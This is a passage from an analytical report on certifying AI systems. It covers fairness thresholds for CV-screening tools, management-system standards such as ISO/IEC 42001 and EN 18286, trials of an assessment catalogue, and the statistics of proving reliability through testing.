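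American hiring law had a number chosen for just that context, but it did not last. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so pressed them to decide by race. One of their examples was New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The fire department could keep the results and risk a lawsuit, or discard them and deny promotions to people who had earned them. It discarded them, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was illegal discrimination.

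The guidelines never made a low impact ratio unlawful by itself, since an employer could defend its procedure by validating it. But validation costs money and may fail, so the pressure that the lawyers describe is plausible. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC has approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines. The vote was 2–1 on 8 December 2026, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC's summary of the plan, which the National Law Review quoted in July, also left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. A certifier that had picked 0.8 because the EEOC used it would now need another reason for that threshold.

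Another reply is to stop requiring exact equality. According to *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), allowing a small margin of error between groups leaves many models that meet the conditions on FPR, FNR and PPV together, even when base rates differ moderately. For example, if the base rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, the identity allows a tool to have PPVs of 0.82 and 0.78, FNRs of 0.22 and 0.18, and FPRs of 0.17 and 0.15, respectively. No gap is larger than 0.04, and the impact ratio is 0.88.

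Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a tool which almost satisfies their conditions must either be almost perfect or serve groups with almost equal base rates. This is compatible with the more hopeful finding, because the result depends on how large a deviation counts as "almost". With a base rate of 0.2 for women, the same leeway in PPV and FNR still leaves false positive rates of 0.17 and 0.06. Tolerance works well when the groups have similar base rates or the tool is very accurate. The committee also has to choose the margin, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.04 to 0.02 or 0.10.

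A legislature can also require companies to disclose the figures and let readers judge. New York City's law on automated hiring tools makes auditors calculate impact ratios but, as Filippi and colleagues note, sets no limit for them. Somebody still has to choose what to disclose, and the city's choice of the median as the cut-off for scores can hide a gap that appears at the cut-off the employer actually uses. The available data also influence the choice, because an auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the tool's output and the applicants' groups, but can calculate error rates only by knowing who was qualified. Without a limit for the tool to meet, a certifier can confirm little more than that the figures are correct.

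### One limit for every sector

Even if a committee agreed on what to measure, it would struggle to set one limit for every kind of algorithmic system. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general standard can require risk management and documentation and can name suitable tests for tasks such as classification or prediction, but cannot set error limits that make sense everywhere. A share of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease.

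Experts can disagree widely even within one sector. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times worse than raising a false alarm. Limits based on those estimates would differ greatly.

Bisconti and Galisai propose a two-layer remedy. The general standard would define the tests and include "hooks", places where a separate standard for one sector, called a profile, can insert its own limits. A profile for hospital triage software could set a minimum sensitivity (1 − FNR) and specificity (1 − FPR) at stated base rates, and require reliable confidence estimates for each demographic group. A profile for railways could use the same tests with quite different limits, so laboratories would need only one set of methods and skills.

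Stating the base rate matters because the share of qualified people on a shortlist depends on it. If a CV-screening tool has false positive and false negative rates of 0.2, 80% of the people it shortlists are qualified when half of the applicants are, but only 50% when a fifth of them are.

A limit also needs a rule for systems that can give different outputs for the same input. An assessor might measure an error rate of 0.04 on one run and 0.06 on the next, when the limit is 0.05. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining a result as reproducible if the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, and having laboratories report how much it varied. The committee could require this, but it would still have to decide how much variation is too much.

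Their layered scheme seems to put the decisions in the right place, but a committee writing a recruitment profile would still face the same choice between PPV, error rates and selection rates as the general committee, and would draw on the same limited supply of experts. Recruitment may itself be too broad a sector, since a hospital hiring surgeons and a farm hiring fruit pickers have different reasons to fear a bad hire. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology might each assume that the other is checking a particular safeguard.

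Where nobody knows the right limit, they suggest releasing a system in stages and monitoring it for early signs of harm. An employer could let the CV tool score applicants for a few vacancies while recruiters still read every CV, and rely on it more only if it agreed with the recruiters or proved better than them. This avoids inventing a number at the start, but someone eventually has to decide what result would justify the next stage.

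### What the score measures

A tool can do well on all of these numbers and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named for. The CV tool's maker may call its output "suitability", but the tool was trained on past hiring decisions, so the score may mostly reflect how closely an applicant resembles people recruiters liked. If the certifier also uses recruiters' decisions to decide who was "qualified", a tool that reproduced those decisions exactly, prejudices included, would show no errors for men or women. It would even meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions, because its predictions would be perfect.

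Tests of general-purpose models have the same weakness. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews 445 articles on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare large language models. If a benchmark for "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". The review links poor validity to weakly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and policy without solid evidence. It offers a checklist for benchmark designers but acknowledges that concrete best practices are hard to identify. Before accepting a benchmark score as proof of "safety" or "reasoning", a certifier would have to show that the tasks measure that quality.

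Employment testing has dealt with this problem for much longer. Under the EEOC guidelines, an employer can validate a procedure by showing that its results predict important parts of job performance, that its content is representative of the work, or that it measures a characteristic that matters for the job. The guidelines call only the last of these construct validity. They also caution that evidence good enough to justify a pass or fail decision may not be enough to justify ranking applicants, as the CV tool does. Evidence that the tool reliably rejects applicants without a nursing licence does not show that a nurse who scores 84 is better than one who scores 79.

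There is now a dispute over how much of this evidence American law will require. The Office of Legal Counsel considers selection procedures presumptively job-related and would hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), where she says the question to ask of any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

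A private standard could require an answer regardless of the law. The certifier would then need records of how people performed after the tool scored them, but employers have such records only for the people they hired.

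## What existing certificates examine

A company can get an AI certificate today without settling any of these questions, because the certificate may cover only how the company works, not its software. Other schemes examine individual systems. The seal on a seller's website can look much the same either way, so an employer choosing a CV tool has to read the certificate to find out what the certifier examined.

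### Certifying the company

The main standard for organisations is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems and applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). ISO/IEC 42001 is also now a European standard (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*, 2026), but the European Commission found it unsuitable for supporting the AI Act, and it does not bring the presumption of conformity with the Act.

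A company that wants the certificate first chooses which parts of its business to have certified, after considering its legal duties, its contracts and what the people affected expect of it. If the maker of the CV tool also sold software that scores video interviews, it could have only the CV team certified.

The company then writes down criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. ISO/IEC 42001 requires such criteria but does not supply them. The company uses them to assess what could go wrong, how likely that is, and what it would mean for the company, for individuals and for society. It must also carry out an impact assessment, which covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For the CV tool, such misuse might include ranking accountants with a version that learned from nursing applications.

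Next, the company chooses controls, measures that contain or reduce a risk. An annex lists 38 of them, such as recording where data came from, keeping event logs and giving outsiders a way to report harm. The company compares its choices with the list and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each control. It may leave out a control that it judged unnecessary in its own risk assessment. Management then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

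Under many of the controls, the company must set its own requirements. The control on testing, for example, requires the company to define its tests and the criteria for using them. The accompanying guidance suggests including acceptable error rates, but companies need not follow it or justify ignoring it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes how an outside certifier examines all this in two stages. In the first, auditors review the documents and the design of the management system. In the second, they check whether the company works that way. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, and the company needs a new certification audit to renew it. Between visits, the company has to audit itself, hold management reviews and repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes a significant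 change.

### Who may do the certifying

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, but until July 2025 certifiers had only the general rules for management-system audits to follow. Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic both obtained certificates before then. That July, ISO and IEC published additional rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) presents as a supplement to the general ones.

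The new rules focus first on auditors' competence. Under iTeh Standards' *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), each auditor needs the equivalent of a university education, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least a year of experience related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. The team as a whole must understand bias, data quality and machine learning. A year of AI-related experience is a short time to learn to judge whether a fairness test suits a hiring tool, although the certifier can bring in technical experts. Team leaders normally need experience of three audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but until the end of 2027 they can qualify with three audits of information-security management instead.

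A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under another name. It cannot outsource the certification. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need this material, the audit must wait until the client grants access. But the certifier decides whether they need it, and could reasonably conclude that they can audit a management system without seeing any code.

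The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A certified management system therefore does not entitle a company to put a mark on its CV tool. A separate product scheme could use the certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid repeating work, but the tool would still have to meet that scheme's own requirements.

### How a certified company can sell a biased tool

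Suppose the maker of the CV tool decides that an impact ratio of 0.6 is acceptable. In a test on last year's applications, the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 31 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.62. The company records the result, a director accepts the remaining risk, and the team schedules another test for the following year. An auditor who asks for the criterion, the test record and the director's approval will find all three in order.

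If the men and women were equally well qualified, this tool treats women badly. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no number that the auditor could compare with the company's 0.6, and it lists fairness only as an example of an objective that an organisation might choose. A tool that fails the company's own test may still go on sale, because the guidance recommends that the company "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", and managing them could mean adding a warning to the manual.

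The auditor does have some power. The company must commit to meeting the law, and the audit team must know the legal obligations that apply to AI, so the company would find it hard to defend a criterion that plainly conflicted with discrimination law. A company that had never considered how its tool affects women would also struggle to pass, because the impact assessment has to cover groups of people. A certified company is probably more likely than an uncertified rival to know about any bias in its tool. Whether it has done anything about the bias depends on the risks its management was willing to accept.

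### What EN 18286 asks for instead

EN 18286, the only harmonised standard for the AI Act so far, is also a standard for organisations, but its purpose is narrower. According to CEN, it is primarily for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service, and is meant to help them meet their legal requirements. An employer that only uses a CV tool could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it uses the tool, but EN 18286 is not mainly intended for such employers.

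ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act also define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and has organisations look for whatever might help or hinder their objectives. Under this definition, slow sales of the CV tool could count as a risk, and so could the rejection of qualified applicants. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company cannot satisfy the Act by showing that it has protected its own objectives.

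BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists the standard's contents, which include consultation on fundamental rights, estimates of the risk and impact for affected people, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents, data management, suppliers and changes to the system. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the October 2025 draft as turning Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, into controls that a company can implement and an auditor can check. Companies can combine EN 18286 with ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001, which CEN expects will save them duplicate work.

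These duties make a biased tool harder to overlook than it would be under ISO/IEC 42001. A maker that consulted women's organisations and followed up complaints would have trouble claiming it did not know about the bias. But EN 18286 covers only how the maker manages quality, so it sets no limit on how biased the tool may be.

### Examining a single system

The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, is one of the most detailed public methods for assessing a single system. It is essentially a long questionnaire about six dimensions of trustworthiness: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The institute wrote it with the AI Act in mind but finished it before the Act was final.

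Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, set out how an assessment proceeds:

1. The assessor describes the system and decides where it ends and the surrounding software begins.
2. The assessor goes through its life cycle, from the collection of data to operation and maintenance.
3. For each dimension, the assessor rates how much damage a failure could do. The dimensions with enough at stake get a detailed examination.
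4. Within each of those dimensions, the assessor identifies the risks, sets objectives, chooses criteria for deciding whether the system meets them, and lists the measures taken. A judgement on the whole dimension follows.
5. The assessor looks for conflicts between dimensions and then decides whether the system passes.

For the CV tool, one risk in the fairness dimension is that it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The objective might be similar false negative rates for women and men, and the criterion a gap of no more than 0.05. The measures could include better training data and a test before every release. The assessor would then judge whether the evidence shows that the gap meets the criterion. A conflict is likely to arise in the last step, because testing for ethnic bias requires data on applicants' ethnicity, and data protection gives the company a reason not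 to collect it.

This examines the tool much more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, but the catalogue does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. The applicant has to propose a limit and defend it.

### Two trials on an art installation

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried the catalogue on *RIOT*, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam records the viewer's face, and software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, which determines how the film continues. The software, EmoPy, was open-source and fairly well documented, but its developers no longer worked on it.

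In the first trial, published in February 2025, the researchers rated two of the six dimensions, transparency and "safety and security", as low risk and the other four as medium. They examined two of the medium-risk dimensions, reliability and fairness. They concluded that reliability would be certifiable if the testing and documentation improved, but that fairness was not certifiable because the developers had defined no fairness metrics or groups to compare and had hardly analysed bias.

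Nobody had disclosed which trained model the installation used or which emotions that model recognised, so the researchers assumed the installation used the standard EmoPy model with four emotions. The former lead developer answered questions but no longer remembered every detail. Because there was no team to fix the faults, the assessment could only end in a pass or a fail.

The trial also exposed weaknesses in the method. The catalogue gave little guidance on how to answer its questions, and some were nearly duplicates, which slowed the work. It relied on documents and did not require the assessor to examine the code directly. Autischer and colleagues see this as an advantage for companies with trade secrets, but it means an assessor may learn only what the developers chose to write down.

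For the second trial, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) rebuilt the software to test and improve it. The rebuilt version of the original was right about 54% of the time. Its average confidence in its answers was 27%, barely above the 25% it would have had if it had given all four emotions equal probability. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction is spread over the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. The original documentation had shown none of this.

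They then built a larger model, added a third collection of photographs, and labelled the faces by gender, race and age. The table shows the new model's results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 68.2% |
| Accuracy for women and for men | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | 45.6% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.9% |
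| Average confidence | 78.7% |

The researchers passed the new model on both reliability and fairness. The minimum accuracy was 60%, but the paper does not explain why. It calls the gaps between men and women and between racial groups acceptable without stating a limit for either. Accuracy for people over 70 was well below 60%, but the researchers passed the model anyway because they could find no more photographs of older people, who were not the film's main audience. They acknowledge that this problem would have to be solved before the model was put to another use. The maker of a CV tool could hardly justify a pass on the same grounds, since EU law forbids age discrimination in hiring.

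The improvement in reliability is also less clear than it looks. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of photographs, so some of the gain may be due to easier pictures. The old model was trained to get the direction of its output right, but not its size. Confidence scores usually depend on that size, so the 27% may be a poor measure of the model's reliability. If the new model's confidence and accuracy were measured on the same photographs, it is overconfident by about ten percentage points, which is not obviously more reliable than having low confidence.

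The fairness figures also relied on labels from another program, FairFace, which estimates race, gender and age from a photograph. Any errors in those labels carried over into the test.

In the second trial, the team had no time to examine four dimensions, including two it had rated as medium risk. The researchers were also assessing their own work, so a pass is a declaration in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Autischer and colleagues make clear that it did not show compliance with the AI Act either, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and cannot replace the assessment procedure that the Act requires. The trial is still a good argument for using the catalogue during development. To answer the fairness questions, the team had to get demographic data that the original software never had, and the data revealed the problem with older faces.

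### Four other schemes

Besides writing standards, the IEEE runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd. IEEE-trained assessors examine a particular system against the criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy that are relevant to its use. If the system passes, its owner may display the programme's mark. The City of Vienna was an early holder, in 2021. People can also earn a CertifAIEd credential as assessors, so a buyer cannot tell from the name alone whether it refers to an assessed product or a trained person.

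The Maltese state set up the Malta Digital Innovation Authority in 2018 to certify "innovative technology arrangements", which at first meant blockchain systems and smart contracts. It extended the scheme to AI the following year. Certification is voluntary. The applicant submits a blueprint of what the system does and how, an auditor registered with the authority checks the system against it, and the authority issues the certificate. A "forensic node" must record the system's activity in case somebody later has to investigate it. The authority has since added a sandbox for young companies that are not ready for a full audit.

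An audit against a blueprint can detect when a CV tool does something its maker did not describe. But if the blueprint describes a tool that ranks applicants by their similarity to past hires, the tool can match it perfectly, repeat old prejudices and still be certified, unless the authority's own requirements rule this out.

The Digital Trust Label, developed by the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, is meant for the general public. It applies to one digital service, such as a website or an app, and has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair interaction with users. One criterion is that the service tells users when an algorithm makes a decision. An outside auditor, such as the testing company SGS, checks whether the service meets the criteria. An applicant who sees the label on a job portal learns something about how openly the portal treats its users,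 but less about whether it ranks applicants accurately.

Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that the country's media and technology regulator introduced in 2022. A company answers questions about its procedures under 11 principles, runs technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability on its own computers, and receives a report rather than a certificate. The tests have no pass mark, and the regulator has said that a report does not guarantee a system is free of bias. Ten companies tried the first version or commented on it, including X0PA AI, which sells recruitment software.

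In 2023 the regulator made the AI Verify toolkit open-source and handed it to a foundation, which added tools for testing large language models in 2024. A 2025 pilot paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, bringing in outside examiners that the original toolkit lacked. These numbers are counts of trial participants, not of systems that have met a particular standard.

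### Whether the system does any good

All these schemes are designed mainly to prevent harm. In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A CV tool could satisfy all ten without helping any employer make a better hire or any qualified applicant get an interview.

The ten instruments range from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to Microsoft's software for developers. They include ISO/IEC 42001, CertifAIEd and the Digital Trust Label, but not Malta's scheme, AI Verify or the Fraunhofer catalogue. Each was rated strong, partial or none on several points. The table gives some of the ratings for five of them. One of the five, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

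| Instrument | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Life cycle | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| NIST framework | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | None |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |

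The finding about benefit is believable, since the instruments mostly exist to manage risk or support compliance. The individual ratings deserve more caution because they are the authors' own judgements from published documents, and the text refers to eight points of comparison while the published table has seven. ISO/IEC 42001 is rated "none" for market signal, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* reports that Microsoft requires some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to have the certificate, which is surely some kind of market signal.

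The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, also has an interest in the conclusion. At least one author belongs to the Council, which is separate from the body that developed the Swiss label.

Under the paper's proposed certification scheme, an independent body would examine systems in use and award certificates at several levels, much as LEED does for green buildings. The lowest level would rely on evidence that responsible companies already collect, and higher levels would require increasingly strong evidence of benefit. The maker of a CV-screening tool might first submit its risk records and fairness tests, and later show that employers who use the tool hire people who do better in the job. Results would have to be comparable between products, and the certifier would have to be free of conflicts of interest with the AI industry. The people affected would help define what counts as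 a benefit.

One objection is that companies cannot yet measure all this. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that the leading AI developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so the remaining work is mostly to standardise and verify them. Thresholds could rise as methods improve. This is a fair answer for the lowest level but a much weaker one for the higher levels, because the existing records are largely about risk, and the paper itself says there is no mature, widely adopted way to measure benefit. A small maker of CV tools may also have far fewer records than a leading AI developer.

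Another objection is that private certifiers lack parliaments' democratic mandate to set rules for AI. In response, the paper proposes that the law set the minimum, standards turn it into technical requirements, and certifiers check whether companies meet them. Because legislation is slow, certifiers could also start before it passes. As evidence that legislators want such help, the paper cites a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations that verify AI systems against goals set by the state.

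The Connecticut arrangement answers the objection because the state chooses the goals. It is less clear that a voluntary scheme would. Someone would have to decide whether a CV tool benefits society by filling vacancies faster, finding better employees or giving overlooked applicants a chance, and these aims can conflict. Involving the people affected would help, but the scheme would still need a rule for choosing between an employer's interest in a short list and applicants' interest in being on it.

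The paper describes a third objection, that buyers may not care enough, as perhaps the most practical. Many choose software by price, speed or brand. The paper therefore proposes building certification into purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance premiums. Its model is SOC 2, a voluntary American standard for auditing how service companies protect customer data, which spread because large customers began to demand it from their suppliers. Microsoft's requirement shows that the same can happen with AI, although the certificate it asks for examines the supplier's management and need not involve a test of the product.

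## What tests and mathematical proofs can guarantee

A certifier can test the CV tool on only a small share of the applications it will process. Arithmetic partly determines what the certifier can conclude about the rest, and the same arithmetic applies to hiring software, surgery and driverless cars. A mathematical proof can cover untested cases, but only for a property that someone has defined exactly.

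### What a clean record shows

Suppose the certifier runs the tool on 300 applications from clearly qualified people and it rejects none of them. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the probability that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

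(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works well when *n* is above 30.

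If a tool passes 300 tests without a failure, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. The 95% describes the method, not this particular tool. A tool that fails 1% of the time or more would pass all 300 tests at most about 5% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the certifier needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

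One failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. A certifier who wants to allow for one failure and still show a failure rate below 1% has to plan for 473 tests.

The calculation also assumes that the maker gets only one attempt. A tool that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of handling 300 applications without a failure. If the maker keeps making changes that don't improve the tool and retesting it on 300 new applications, the tool has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A certifier who sees only the last run would be misled about how often the tool fails.

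Testing a tool on a small group requires a much larger pool of applicants. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, about 15,000 people must apply to supply 300 of its members. If only a fifth of those members are qualified, a certifier measuring how often the tool rejects qualified members needs 75,000 applicants to get 300 who are qualified.

Employers rarely have that many applicants for one job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications screened by one company, pymetrics, and found an average of 2,404 per position. A group making up 2% of applicants would supply about 48 of these, and 48 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Artificial records can increase the number of tests, but they may not resemble real applicants.

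### Error bars on the impact ratio

In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women reached the interview list, an impact ratio of 0.8. But if another 100 men and 100 women had applied, chance alone would have given a somewhat different ratio. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval starts with the logarithm of the ratio, whose random error is roughly symmetrical:

ln(0.8) ± 1.96 × √((1 − 0.4)/40 + (1 − 0.5)/50) = −0.223 ± 0.310

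Converting back from logarithms gives an interval from about 0.59 to 1.09. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives an interval that is symmetrical around the ratio itself, which here would run from about 0.55 to 1.05. By either method, the data are compatible with a tool that fails the four-fifths rule badly and with one that slightly favours women, so this sample is not enough to determine whether the tool passes.

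Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact only if the ratio of selection rates was below 0.8 and the difference between the rates was statistically significant, meaning that a standard test statistic, *z*, was at least 1.96. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, *z* is only 1.42. With 50 men selected, the difference is significant only if the tool selects 36 women or fewer, a ratio of 0.72 or less.

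But a lack of significance does not show that the tool is fair. To confirm a pass, a certifier needs the whole interval to lie above 0.8. The table shows roughly how many applicants that takes if the tool selects half of the men.

| Observed impact ratio | Men and women needed, each |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 155 |
| 0.95 | 275 |
| 0.90 | 615 |
| 0.85 | 2,460 |
| 0.82 | 15,400 |

In large samples, a statistically significant difference is probably real but may be too small to matter. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) points out that even minor differences become significant when there are thousands of applicants. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, selection rates of 50% and 47.5% give a *z* of about 3.5, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.95, which is close to parity.

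*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate in decisions such as hiring, shows how a small sample limits what a test can establish. One of its 34 comparisons had an impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The agent selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of black women, a ratio of 0.774. A separate statistical test also found a difference. But the comparison used only 24 invented profiles, and the paper treats the ratio as a reason to look further, not as a finding about a system in use. It notes that the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error, which makes the rule easy to enforce but also easy to fail by chance.

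Testing more groups and jobs produces more false alarms. If 100 fair tools are each given a test with a 5% false alarm rate, about five will fail. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against black applicants in 136 of 772 positions, or 17.6%. After a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged positions, the share fell to 10.6%.

Pooling data is one way to get a larger sample. The US Uniform Guidelines, as quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), allowed this when the numbers were too small to be reliable. The agencies could then consider results over a longer period, or results from elsewhere if an employer there had used the procedure in the same manner and in similar circumstances. The maker of the CV tool could therefore combine records from several hospitals that hire nurses.

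But pooling can hide adverse impact. Over all the pymetrics applications, the tools recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found no cause for concern in the combined figures. The adverse impact appeared only in the results for individual positions. A certifier therefore has to choose between a precise estimate averaged over many jobs and an uncertain estimate for the job an applicant wants, and should at least publish the uncertainty. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors look for error bars on impact ratios, and for a justification wherever a group was left out because it made up less than 2% of the sample.

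### Systems that must almost never fail

An employer may be able to accept a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in a hundred. Some other systems have to be far more reliable, and engineers worked out decades ago that testing cannot demonstrate that level of reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a well-known target for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Such a strict target is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

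Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system against a similar target. Their example system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. The expected wait for the first failure would be over a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Because one failure is weak evidence, testers would need to wait for about three to distinguish the system from one ten times worse with reasonable confidence, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

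Repairing faults as they appear does not make a program reliable enough. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to project how failure rates would fall as programmers removed bugs. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

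They also asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only a 10% chance of another 9,000. Much more confidence is justified only if the observer had good reasons for it before the test.

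A maker's track record is one possible reason to trust a new product, and management-system certificates rely on something like it. But even if a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh only an 11/12, or about 92%, chance of success. The formula is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of previous products, all successful. It assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no agreed measure of similarity for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

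This problem is much smaller for helmets because their behaviour is continuous. If a helmet protects a head in a drop from 1.5 metres, the laboratory can expect it to do so from 1.4 metres, and a maker can add a safety margin by using thicker foam. But software may handle two nearly identical inputs differently. Its failures come from unexpected combinations of circumstances rather than from too much of some measurable stress, so passing a severe test doesn't show that it would pass milder ones.

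The years of testing that Butler and Finelli calculate apply to systems that must run in real time. They acknowledge that testing takes far less time if a system receives few inputs and testers can run it much faster than normal. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even the one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. The CV tool can score applications much faster than employers receive them, but testers also need to know which applicants were qualified, and finding that out is slow.

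### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not use test driving to show their cars were safe enough before selling them.

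When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the insurers' research institute IIHS compared a broader category of crashes over about 50 million of those miles. IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

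Waymo still says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate from RAND's study, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were the same, the rule of three gives about a 5% chance of seeing none, so only a perfect record would come close to significance. Serious injuries are much more common, so the evidence on them is already strong.

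Nearly all of the Waymo record comes from a service that was already open to the public, so it does not refute Kalra and Paddock. The evidence came from trips involving millions of passengers and other road users, and a test track could not have produced it. A regulator who had insisted on that evidence before allowing the service would never have received it. Waymo bases its decision to release each version on other material, including simulations and a written argument that the system is safe, which it calls a safety case.

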